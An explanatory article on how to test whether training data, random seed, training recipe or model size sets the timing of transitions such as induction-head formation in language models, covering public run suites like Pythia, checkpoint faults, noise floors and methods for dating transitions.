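# Testing whether training data, random seed or model size sets the timing of a transition in a language model

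## What a transition is and what could set its timing

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts a little at a time. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss mostly falls smoothly, but some abilities are almost absent for a long time and then mostly develop within a short part of training. Such a change, in the model's behaviour or its internal workings, is called a developmental transition, or transition for short.

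Two models can go through the same transition at nearly the same point in training or at very different points. The timing might depend on the training data, the training settings, the random seed, or the model's size. To find out which of these matter, researchers need to compare runs that differ in only one of them.

### Steps, batches, checkpoints and seeds

At each training step, the model receives a new batch of text sequences and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training program calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. If a batch holds 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, the model processes about a million tokens per step and about two billion by step 2,000.

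A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Researchers date a transition by testing successive checkpoints. The transition step is the first step at which the run meets a stated criterion, and there are several possible criteria. Multiplying this step number by the tokens per step gives the transition's token count. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date the transition.

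A training run is random in both its starting weights and its data order, the sequence in which text reaches the model. A random number generator draws the starting weights, and a single number, the initialization seed, determines the whole draw. A second draw shuffles the training text to set the data order. Some experiments vary only one of the two, while others change both by using what may be called a full seed. *PolyPythias* (2025), one of several suites of ready-made runs for such experiments, extends the openly released Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes.

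### How an induction head completes a pattern

Most of this research uses the same example, a small mechanism inside the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats as their basic action. A head computes a query and a key from the list at each position. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at that position and at every earlier one, then turns the products into shares that add up to one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share for its position, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its share.

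If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, a reader would guess that B comes next. A transformer can make the same prediction with two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so the list at B now also records that A preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second A amounts to "preceded by A". This query matches the key at B because of what the previous-token head wrote there. The induction head therefore attends to B, copies it, and raises the probability of B as the next token. The two heads form a circuit, a set of components that jointly carry out a behaviour.

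The rule works for any A and B and doesn't depend on which words tend to follow which. Researchers can therefore test for it by feeding the model a string of random tokens twice and looking for heads that, at each token in the second copy, attend to the token that followed it in the first.

One layer is not enough, because without a head in an earlier layer the list at B holds nothing about A, and the induction head has nothing to match. This dependence may be part of why the ability appears suddenly, since the induction head helps little until the earlier head is in place.

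### The finding that raised the question

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tracked 34 transformers through training. The models ranged from a single layer to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The team wanted to know whether induction heads account for in-context learning, which they defined as predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

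In models with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, on a geometric average. Oddly, the final score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model.

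The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is perhaps the first one or two per cent of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve flattened steadily except for a bump in this window, where it fell more steeply than just before. After the change, the models were much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

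Models a thousandfold apart in size went through the transition in what looked like the same window. The experiment cannot show that the data determined the timing, and it was not designed to. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and they note that all the models on a given dataset received the same tokens in the same order. The context length was also the same throughout, and the number of tokens per step was the same at the start. Any of these factors, the corpus itself, or other shared parts of the recipe could therefore explain the agreement.

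The agreement is also less precise than it sounds, because each full-scale model had only about 15 checkpoints, at steps that doubled from one to the next. At a million tokens per step, the checkpoints nearest the window lie at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one falls inside the window, so a difference of a billion tokens between two models could go undetected. For the small models, which had a checkpoint every 50 steps, the same paper puts the transition at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The published runs do not show whether the gap between the two windows comes from model size, the slightly different data of the two series or the coarse checkpoints.

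Two further experiments bear on timing. In the first, the team trained some small models only on internet books, and the transition developed in much the same way. But this changed the statistics of the text and its order at once, and the original mixture had also included books. The second experiment, which changed the architecture, is more informative. In "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position, so the model doesn't have to learn a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the transition, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than control models with the same training. This suggests that the text alone does not set the timing, and that how hard the circuit is to build also matters.

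### What could set the timing

Corpus statistics are the most obvious candidate for what sets the timing. An induction head lowers the loss only where a pair of tokens recurs within one context, so training moves the weights towards the circuit at every step if such repeats are common, and hardly at all if they are absent.

Data could set the timing of a transition through the statistics of the corpus or through the order in which the model sees it, and people often call both "the data". An experiment that supports one explanation may count against the other. The same repetitive text can come early or late in training, and a cluster of repetitive documents might trigger the transition. For induction heads, there is some evidence against such an effect of order. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over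 training, not clustered at the transition.

The training recipe consists of the batch size, the context length, the learning-rate schedule and the settings of the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Batch size and context length determine how much text, and how many repeats, the model processes at each step. The learning rate determines how far a step moves the weights, and most schedules begin with a warm-up in which the rate climbs from near zero, which could delay a transition. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with the transition, though they do not believe that any scheduled change caused it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) closely predicted the transition step from batch size and context length, and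 including model size did not improve the prediction.

The initialization seed could affect the timing by chance. Some head's random starting weights may happen to produce something close to a useful attention pattern, so training has to change them less.

A larger model has more heads and so more such chances, which is one way model size could make a transition happen earlier. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger models acquire several abilities earlier on average, though the timing varies widely between runs of the same size. This seems to conflict with the result of Aoyama and colleagues, but one team dated the growth of an attention pattern and the other dated a correct answer to a single prompt. Size is also the only candidate that researchers can't vary entirely on its own, because a model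 of a different size has to start from different weights.

These causes do not exclude one another. The recipe might fix the neighbourhood of a transition and the seed scatter individual runs around it.

### Whether, when and how

Three questions are often confused: whether a model acquires an ability at all, at which training step it does so, and which circuit then implements it. A cause may explain one of these without explaining the others.

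Whether a model acquires an ability can depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many small transformers that were trained on addition and tested on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in seed split into one group that did well on the longer problems and another that did poorly, so an average over these runs doesn't describe any of them.

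The timing of a transition can be measured only in runs where the ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models a number series that starts over partway through and asked for the next number. Some runs of the smaller models never solved the task during training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, but at widely varying steps. A run that failed at the last checkpoint might have succeeded with more training, so whether it counts as "never" or "late" depends on when training stops.

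A behavioural test can detect even less about how a model carries out the ability. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2, an earlier language model, of a second way to build an induction head. A head in an earlier layer finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. This produces the same output with a different circuit. Even when two models use the same kind of head, its location may differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined previous-token attention in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. It emerged around step 1,000 in nearly every run, but the location of the heads responsible varied much more.

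What sets a transition's timing matters most to researchers who study how models work internally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and much of that work examines one trained model, often a small one. As Trott points out, a model is a single combination of architecture, starting weights and training data, and a claim about it needs some reason to carry over when one of these changes. If the corpus and training recipe set the timing of a transition, a cheap small run can forecast when it will happen in an expensive large one. If the timing varies widely with the seed, a single run is only one sample, and the timing observed in a published model is weak evidence about the next model. Olsson and colleagues add the safety concern that harmful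 behaviour might also form abruptly, so anyone who wants to catch it has to know when to look.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss a transition. OLMo, another open family of models, has a public checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and by the first of these the model had already trained on 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues judged that the induction heads had probably formed by then, so for models trained by others they had to use Pythia.

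## Choosing the runs and checking that they differ as intended

Two training runs can differ in initialization seed, data order, model size, corpus or training recipe. Few groups can afford to train dozens of models from scratch, so most attempts to isolate one factor rely on public runs, which do not always differ in the way you would expect from their names.

### Crossing the factors

The simplest test changes one factor from a baseline run and compares the steps at which the two runs transition. This test can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, certain starting weights might lead to an early transition only when certain text arrives early. Crossing the factors, or training a model for every combination of their settings, avoids this problem.

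*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) crossed the two kinds of seed in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Earlier studies had generally let one seed control both the starting weights and the data order. This one took a set of initialization seeds and a set of data-order seeds and trained a model for every pair, which gives a grid with one row per initialization and one column per data order. The two sources of randomness contributed about equally to the spread in final scores. That result may not carry over to the timing of transitions in pretraining, since only the last layer of those models started from random weights. But the grid is just as useful there. If T(i, j) is the transition step in the run with initialization i and data order j, then

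T(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j) + e

Here m is the average over the grid, a(i) is the shift from the initialization, b(j) is the shift from the data order, c(i, j) is a shift specific to that combination, and e is the noise between repeat runs of the same cell. Averaging along a row evens out the effects of data order and gives an estimate of m + a(i), while averaging down a column evens out the effects of initialization and gives an estimate of m + b(j). With only one run per cell, nobody can tell c from e, so at least one cell needs repeat runs.

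Crossing all five factors at two settings each would take 32 runs before any repeats. A smaller plan is to cross the two seeds at one small model size, then change size, corpus and recipe one at a time from the same baseline. Each of those three changes also alters something else. A larger model needs new starting weights, and a new corpus comes in a new order. A new batch size changes the number of tokens per step, so the transition's step and its token count can't both stay the same.

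The table shows how a transition's token count should change if one factor alone set the timing. "Stays" means the count changes by no more than it differs between two runs with identical seeds, data and recipe.

| Factor that sets the timing | New initialization seed | New data order | New model size | New corpus | New recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization seed | Moves | Stays | Scatters without a trend, because the starting weights are new | Stays | Stays |
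| Particular data order | Stays | Moves | Stays | Moves, because the new text has its own order | Stays |
| Corpus statistics | Stays | Stays | Stays | Moves | Stays |
| Training recipe | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Moves |
| Model size | Stays | Stays | Moves with a trend | Stays | Stays |

If every model in the original Pythia suite went through a transition at the same token count, the shared data order could be the cause, but so could the corpus, the batch size or the shape of the learning-rate schedule, which these models also share. The result would be as ambiguous as that of Olsson and colleagues. As the column for a new model size shows, the timing stays the same whether the cause is the data order, the corpus statistics or the recipe. Equal timing across sizes would therefore be evidence against model size and the initialization seed, but it wouldn't distinguish among the other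 three.

If the timing doesn't change when the text arrives in a different order, the particular order was not responsible, but the corpus or the recipe still could be. We should expect stable timing if corpus statistics matter, because two random samples of the corpus can have nearly the same statistics even early in training. After 2.5 billion tokens, a model training on 300 billion has read less than one per cent of the corpus, yet two random samples of that size contain repeated token pairs at almost the same rate. It is therefore premature to call such a transition data-determined until someone has changed the corpus while holding the recipe fixed.

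If the transition happens at about the same time across several runs with different full seeds, neither the initialization nor the data order matters much, unless their effects happen to cancel every time. If the timing varies, either could be responsible, and finding out which requires runs that change only one of them.

### What the public suites vary

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, that share the same data order and the same kind of architecture. They were trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

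This schedule is dense at the very beginning of training but sparse when induction heads are likely to form. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 correspond to 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. Only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their larger models. The learning-rate warm-up also ends in this window, at step 1,430 according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026).

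Models in the original suite differ only in size and, as a result, in their starting weights. A second version of the suite was trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, so models of the same size can be compared across the two corpora. For induction heads this is probably a mild change, because removing duplicate documents leaves most of the repeats within each document.

*PolyPythias* covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It adds nine runs at each size, which use the same corpus, recipe and checkpoint schedule as the original run, but each has a new full seed. The team also released the shuffled text for the different seeds, so it is possible to look up which text a model was trained on at a given step. At 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 had spikes in the loss and ended with unusually poor scores, so a comparison of seeds at that size should report results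 with and without them.

Each seed in this suite produces different training sequences, as well as a different order. The training code, GPT-NeoX, shuffles the documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens (2,048 inputs, plus one more because each token's target is the next one). With a different shuffle, a long document breaks at a different point and shares its sequence with different neighbours. *PolyPythias* therefore uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order".

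The difference matters for induction heads, which help only with repeats within one context. A new seed slightly changes which repeats fall inside the same sequence, though their overall frequency should hardly change over billions of tokens. If the timing stays the same under a new batch composition, that is slightly stronger evidence than a plain reordering would give that the particular order doesn't set the timing. If the timing changes, the packing is another possible explanation.

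To vary the corpus more widely, researchers can use DataDecide, a family of OLMo models released in 2025 to test whether small experiments can predict which corpus will work best. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used DataDecide's one-billion-parameter models. Some pairs had the same starting weights but different corpora, while others shared a corpus but had different starting weights. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, treated models trained on two DataDecide corpora, C4 and Dolma, as families with independent seeds, and did the same with Delphi, another public family.

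Other sets of repeated runs are less complete. *PolyPythias* describes ten GPT-2 runs that Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2021. The runs differ in seed and in size (124 or 355 million parameters), and each has 600 intermediate checkpoints. The 25 MultiBERTs runs differ in seed but are all one size, and only five have intermediate checkpoints. The MultiBERTs are also BERT models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so their transitions may not resemble those of a model that predicts the next token.

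Few suitable runs are available above 410 million parameters. Apart from families such as DataDecide, the main example is a set of ten Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters, which Madaan and colleagues trained from different random seeds in 2024. They analysed 21 checkpoints over 210 billion tokens but, according to *PolyPythias*, did not release the checkpoints. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, they were about ten billion tokens apart, and induction heads had probably formed before the first checkpoint after the start of training.

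If no suite contains the right pair of runs, a researcher can change the data order alone by branching, which means copying a checkpoint and continuing training from it with the remaining text in a different order. This takes less compute than training a second model from scratch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later such models branch, the less their predictions disagree, following a power law. Branching near the start of training is therefore a fairer test than branching just before a transition, which would tend to understate the effect of data order because the two runs share most of the training that led up to the transition.

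### Checking the starting weights and the data order

At 160 million parameters, other public runs are intended to separate the effects of starting weights and data order, which a full seed changes together. Three "data-seed" runs keep the starting weights of the original Pythia-160M and change the data order. Three "weight-seed" runs are meant to keep the data order and change the starting weights. That would make them the natural choice for testing whether the initialization seed affects a transition's timing, but their released checkpoints do not match their name.

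Tang and colleagues discovered the fault while studying subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another by training on output that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model might acquire a preference for elephants from sequences of numbers. Earlier work had suggested that this requires shared starting weights, so the team needed models that shared a data order and nothing else. They checked the released runs in several steps, which also work for any other suite with early checkpoints.

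They first compared the starting weights. Pythia-160M stores its weights in 148 arrays, of which 98 start at fixed values whatever the seed, so only the other 50 can differ between initializations. At step 0, these 50 arrays in the weight-seed runs differed from the original's by a relative distance of about √2. Two independent random draws should give this result, because long random arrays are nearly perpendicular, and the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times that length. These runs would therefore have passed a check made only at step 0.

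At step 1, however, all 50 arrays matched the original Pythia-160M exactly. The learning rate is zero on the first step, so the weights should not have changed from step 0, but something had overwritten them.

To confirm which starting weights the models had trained from, the team looked at the embedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for each token, plus padding rows that belong to no token in the training text. Only weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, changes the padding rows, so each one should end training as a scaled-down copy of itself at the start. The team compared the rows using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrays that differ only in scale and near 0 for unrelated ones. Between step 1 and the final checkpoint, the similarity exceeded 0.999999997 in all three weight-seed runs, which confirmed that the models had trained from the original's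 starting weights.

The team's other comparisons of starting weights came out as expected. The three full-seed runs they examined had different starting weights, and the data-seed runs had the same starting weights as the original run.

The embedding rows of real tokens served as a check on the data order. Early in training, a token's row changes only if the token has occurred in the text, because the effect of weight decay is still too small to show at the precision of the saved weights. Most tokens occur in the first batch, so only a small set of rare tokens still have unchanged rows, and which tokens these are depends on which text came first. Two runs with the same data order should therefore have the same unchanged rows at each early checkpoint.

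Tang and colleagues compared these sets using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no tokens in common. When they tested the method against the actual training text of Pythia-160M, it was accurate except in one weight-seed run between steps 1 and 2, where some updates may have been too small to detect.

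The fingerprints also showed that no data-seed run had the same data order as the full-seed run with the same number, although each should have. The data-seed runs' orders differed from the original's too, so these runs still change the order while holding the starting weights fixed. But if they had matched the full-seed runs, the pairs would have had the same order and different starting weights, a comparison the weight-seed runs failed to provide.

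### A gradient left over in the optimizer

If the weight-seed runs had the same starting weights and data order as the original run, they should have been nearly exact copies of it. Tang and colleagues compared the change in their weights between steps 1 and 2 with the same change in the original run. They expected a cosine similarity close to 1 but found 0.67, so the runs were not nearly exact copies.

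They traced the discrepancy to Adam, the optimizer. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the weights change, and Adam bases each update on running averages of the current and past gradients. The learning rate was zero on the first step, so the weights didn't change, but Adam still added the gradient to its averages. The team suspected that the training program had computed this gradient at each run's own random weights, and that those weights were then replaced with the original's while the old gradient remained in Adam's averages.

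To test this explanation, they used the bias of the model's final normalization layer, which is exactly zero at step 1 and whose gradient has an exact formula. From each run's weights at step 0, they calculated the update that Adam would have made if it had kept the old gradient. The predicted and observed updates had a cosine similarity of 0.997 in all three runs. The weight-seed runs are therefore repeats of Pythia-160M with a small disturbance at the start. By step 143,000, these runs were about as far from the original in weight space as the data-seed runs, which were trained on the text in a different order throughout.

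The fault undermines any study that used these runs to isolate initialization. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found highly consistent results across the weight-seed runs and somewhat more variation across the data-seed runs. They suggested that data order may have a somewhat larger effect than initialization. But they had compared changing the data order with changing almost nothing, so the comparison can't show whether initialization matters less than data order, as much, or more. Their results for full-seed runs don't depend on the faulty runs. Likewise, if a transition occurred at a similar time across the weight-seed runs, that would not be evidence that initialization has little effect on its timing.

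Tang and colleagues trained seven replacement models, all the size of Pythia-160M. Three used the original version of the training code. Two of these, wc1 and wc2, have new initializations but keep the original data order. The third, Rerun1234, repeats Pythia-160M with the same seeds as the original. wc1 and wc2 differ from Rerun1234 only in their starting weights. They also differ from the released Pythia-160M in the hardware used for training, so it was worth training a fresh baseline.

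The other four models used a newer version of the code. One repeats the original, and one has a third initialization. The remaining two trained on a different corpus, DCLM-baseline, one with the original initialization and one with wc1's. They make it possible to change the corpus while keeping the starting weights fixed.

The newer code also unintentionally changed the learning rate schedule. In the old code, the learning rate reaches its minimum around step 115,000 and stays there, but in the new code it keeps falling until the last step. The repeat of the original on the new code therefore trained at a higher rate through the second half of the run, and its cumulative learning rate was about six per cent higher. Tang and colleagues noticed this because the padding rows had shrunk more than they should have. The change probably matters little for a transition in the first few thousand steps,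 but it could shift a later one.

A wrong checkpoint can also turn up in the middle of a run. Wang and colleagues found that the public Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000 has the wrong contents. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, but the checkpoint between them appears to come from a different run. Someone searching for transitions could mistake this for an abrupt change in the model. Comparing each checkpoint with the ones before and after it catches such errors.

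### The noise floor

Even runs with the same seeds, data and recipe can produce different models. The difference in transition step between two such runs is the noise floor, and a smaller difference between two seeds or two corpora is not evidence that the seed or corpus affects the timing.

The drift starts with rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice, one addition at a time, gives 1.00 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A gradient is a sum over many tokens, which training programs divide among several graphics processors (GPUs). A different number of processors, a different division of the batch or a different software version can change the order of addition. Some GPU operations add numbers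 in whatever order the parts finish, so even two runs on the same machine may differ. Each tiny difference changes the weights, which changes the next gradient, and over thousands of steps the gap between the runs can grow large.

Rerun1234 gives some idea of the size of the effect. It had the same seeds, data order and code version as Pythia-160M, but Tang and colleagues trained it on 8 GPUs instead of 32. They then measured how strongly a preference passed from one model to the other. The transfer was only about as strong as between models that share starting weights but were trained on the same text in different orders, so by this measure the rerun had diverged from the original about as much as if its data had been reshuffled.

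Even so, when teacher and student came from the same checkpoint of the same run, the strength of transfer changed over training in much the same way in the rerun as in the original. Two runs can apparently develop on a similar timetable even if they end up with quite different weights. But this is only one pair of runs, and the team tracked the change at checkpoints thousands of steps apart, so the result can't be used to estimate the noise floor for an early transition such as the formation of induction heads.

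Restarting a run from a checkpoint may also introduce noise. Wang and colleagues found that the public loss record of Pythia-410M combines two runs, whose losses differ by up to 0.019 where they overlap. In the record of Pythia-1B, which combines three runs, the overlapping losses agree almost to the last digit. The difference in Pythia-410M may come from rounding or from an unrecorded change of settings.

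A researcher can measure the noise floor by repeating the baseline several times, with checkpoints close together around the transition, and calculating the standard deviation s of the step at which the transition occurs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If the noise is roughly normal, two runs with identical settings will differ by more than about 2.8 × s one time in twenty. If s is 100 steps, that threshold is about 280 steps, so a gap of 200 steps between two single runs could be noise alone.

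For seeds, comparing spreads makes more sense. If the effects of initialization and noise are independent, the variance across runs with different initializations is the sum of the variances due to each. For example, if the standard deviation is 100 steps across repeats of one run and 260 steps across runs with new initializations, the standard deviation due to initialization is √(260² − 100²) = 240 steps. With three or four runs of each kind, both measured standard deviations are rough estimates, so a small difference between them is weak evidence that the seed matters.

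Repeat runs don't need much compute. If a transition happens near step 1,500, a run of 5,000 steps is enough, which is 3.5 per cent of Pythia's full training. The learning rate must still follow the full run's schedule, because shortening the schedule to 5,000 steps would change the training recipe.

Forcing a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order makes repeats on the same machine agree exactly, but the measured noise floor of zero is then misleading. A gap of twenty steps between two seeds would look like an effect of the seed, even if switching from 8 GPUs to 32 could have produced one just as large. Repeats are more informative if they vary something that should not matter, such as the number of GPUs, or if the starting weights are changed very slightly.

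The faulty weight-seed runs already provide an experiment of this kind. Together with the original Pythia-160M, they make four runs with the same starting weights, data order and intended recipe, which differ at the start mainly by one leftover gradient. The spread in their transition steps gives a rough estimate of the noise floor without any new training. For induction heads, the estimate can only be coarse because the public checkpoints near the transition are a thousand steps apart.

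## Dating the transition in each run

A transition often takes hundreds of steps or more, so its date depends on which moment is used. Suppose a run's induction score is 0.05 up to step 512, 0.10 at step 1,000, 0.60 at step 2,000 and 0.70 from step 3,000 onward. The score starts to climb around step 900, climbs fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and first exceeds 0.5 at step 2,000. The model may not answer a particular prompt correctly until step 3,000. Each of these is a reasonable date for the transition, so a gap between two runs means little if one is dated by the start of the climb and the other by the first correct answer.

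This example uses Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score, which is a head's average attention to the correct earlier token in the repeated-string test for induction heads. Researchers usually track the highest-scoring head in the model. In the formulas below, m(t) is the value of such a measure at step t.

### Five ways to turn a curve into a date

The simplest method is to choose a threshold θ and take the first crossing:

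T = the smallest t for which m(t) ≥ θ

This assumes that a given value means the same thing in every run, which is often false. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained with larger batches ended with lower prefix-matching scores. A threshold of 0.5 could date such a model's transition too late, or miss it entirely, if its induction heads formed early but stayed weak. A score can also be high by chance, particularly when the context is short and a head has few tokens to attend to. In the same team's simulation, a score had to reach 0.72 to be distinguishable from random attention with a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 with 16 tokens.

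The first crossing of a threshold is also a poor date for an ability that comes and goes, since a single lucky checkpoint can set it. This problem arises in studies of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) dated grokking in modular arithmetic by the first evaluation with more than 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, and tracked later relapses separately. But most of its standard runs could stop early once training and test accuracy both exceeded 99 per cent, and runs that stopped could not show a later relapse. It is safer to keep training, require the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints, and report any later fall.

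The steepest slope avoids the choice of a threshold. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints t₁ and t₂, the researcher calculates

slope = [m(t₂) − m(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

and takes the midpoint of the steepest pair as the date. This assumes one main climb, and noise easily misleads it because it relies on differences between single measurements. It also works badly with unevenly spaced checkpoints. If the score rises from 0.02 to 0.04 between steps 1 and 2, the slope is 0.02 per step. A rise from 0.10 to 0.60 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 has a slope of only 0.0005 per step, so the method would date the transition to the first two steps of training. Measuring the slope per doubling of the step number fixes this example, but it can move the date in other runs.

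Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to the score, for an initial flat phase, a climb and a plateau:

m(t) ≈ a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k₁) + d·max(0, t − k₂)

The fitting program finds the values of the two break points, k₁ and k₂, and the other constants that minimise the squared error. The first break point, k₁, is the transition step. Because the fit uses the whole curve, one noisy checkpoint has less effect on the date. But the program will find a break point even in a curve with no transition, so the team first had to exclude the models whose scores were no better than chance. The fitted date can also fall between two checkpoints, which makes it look more precise than the data allow.

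The first break point marks the start of the climb, whereas a threshold is usually crossed partway up, so the choice between them can change an experiment's conclusion. When Aoyama and colleagues varied how much of the text contained repeated token pairs, the steepness of the climb changed, but its start time did not detectably change. A threshold would have dated the flatter curves later, and a reader might have concluded that scarce repeats delay the onset.

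The fourth method uses an answer instead of a score. Baherwani and colleagues gave the model a prompt x with a known next token y* and defined the date as

T = the smallest t for which y* is the model's most probable next token

A binary search located the transition without testing all 154 Pythia checkpoints. It began with the final checkpoint. If the answer there was right, the next test was near the middle, and the search continued in the earlier half after a right answer or the later half after a wrong one. This takes about eight tests, and the transition is dated to the midpoint between the last checkpoint with a wrong answer and the first with a right one.

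Binary search works only if the model never loses the ability after acquiring it. The team reports that it checked this assumption and that it held. Where it fails, the search can miss the first success. For example, a model might answer correctly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, fail from step 3,000 to step 40,000, and then succeed for good. The search finds a right answer near step 66,000 and a wrong one near step 28,000, so it never tests the early checkpoints and returns a date just after step 40,000. For a new task, it is worth testing every checkpoint in at least a few runs.

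The last method needs no test of ability at all. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) fitted a hidden Markov model to general measurements of networks trained with different seeds. Such a model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, and that each state tends to produce certain measurements. If sᵢ is the state at checkpoint i and xᵢ is the list of measurements there, the probability of a whole run is

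P(s₁) · P(x₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · P(x₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂) · P(x₃ | s₃) · …

The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating which state each checkpoint is in and adjusting the probabilities to match. The date of a transition is the checkpoint where the most likely state changes. *PolyPythias* applied the method to 14 statistics of the weights, including their average size and variance, and used five states for every model size.

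A hidden Markov model allows a run to return to an earlier state, and the fitted model included such returns in the two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. But a change of state may not correspond to a change in any ability, and with a fixed number of states, slow drift can look like a series of jumps. The standard model also assumes that the chance of leaving a given state is the same at every checkpoint, although early Pythia checkpoints are a few steps apart and later ones are a thousand steps apart.

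### What the checkpoint grid allows

If a Pythia run fails a test at step 1,000 and passes it at the next checkpoint, step 2,000, the transition happened somewhere between the two, and a date of 1,500 is just the midpoint of that interval. Two runs with transitions at steps 1,050 and 1,950 would both get this date, despite being 900 steps apart. Transitions at steps 1,990 and 2,010 are only 20 steps apart but would be dated 1,500 and 2,500.

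A measured spread of zero is weak evidence that runs agree. In *PolyPythias*, for example, all the 160-million-parameter runs were first seen in the new state at the step-2,000 checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at step 1,000, so their transitions could have been almost a thousand steps apart. If the transitions were spread evenly between those two checkpoints, their standard deviation would be about 290 steps, but the measured value would still be zero.

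Recording each date as an interval is more accurate. If run A made the transition between steps a₁ and a₂ and run B between b₁ and b₂, then B followed A by at least b₁ − a₂ and at most b₂ − a₁ steps. For neighbouring Pythia intervals, such as 1,000 to 2,000 and 2,000 to 3,000, the gap could be anything from zero to 2,000 steps. Where scores are available, they can help order the runs. A run at 0.4 at step 1,000 is probably ahead of one at 0.1, even if both cross 0.5 before step 2,000. Dating the transition more precisely requires retraining the first few thousand steps and saving more checkpoints.

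Checkpoints can be sparse even when researchers train their own models from scratch. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per model, a million tokens apart at first but 100 million apart after the first 100 million tokens. They therefore estimated the break points of the later transitions from a few widely spaced measurements.

### Runs that never make the transition

Statisticians call an event's time censored when they don't know it exactly. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of censoring, and all three occur here. A transition date between two checkpoints is interval-censored. If the ability is already present at the first checkpoint after initialization, as induction heads probably are in OLMo, the date is left-censored, since the transition came at some unknown earlier step. If the ability is still absent at the end of training, the date is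 right-censored, like the death of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends, and any transition would come after the last checkpoint.

Leaving out the right-censored runs, where training ends before the transition, makes slow models look faster than they are. Suppose three of five small models make the transition at steps 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000, and the other two have not made it when training ends at step 143,000. Five larger models make it at steps 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000. Among the runs that made the transition, the average step is 40,000 for the small models and 50,000 for the large ones. The small models seem faster only because their average leaves out the two slowest runs.

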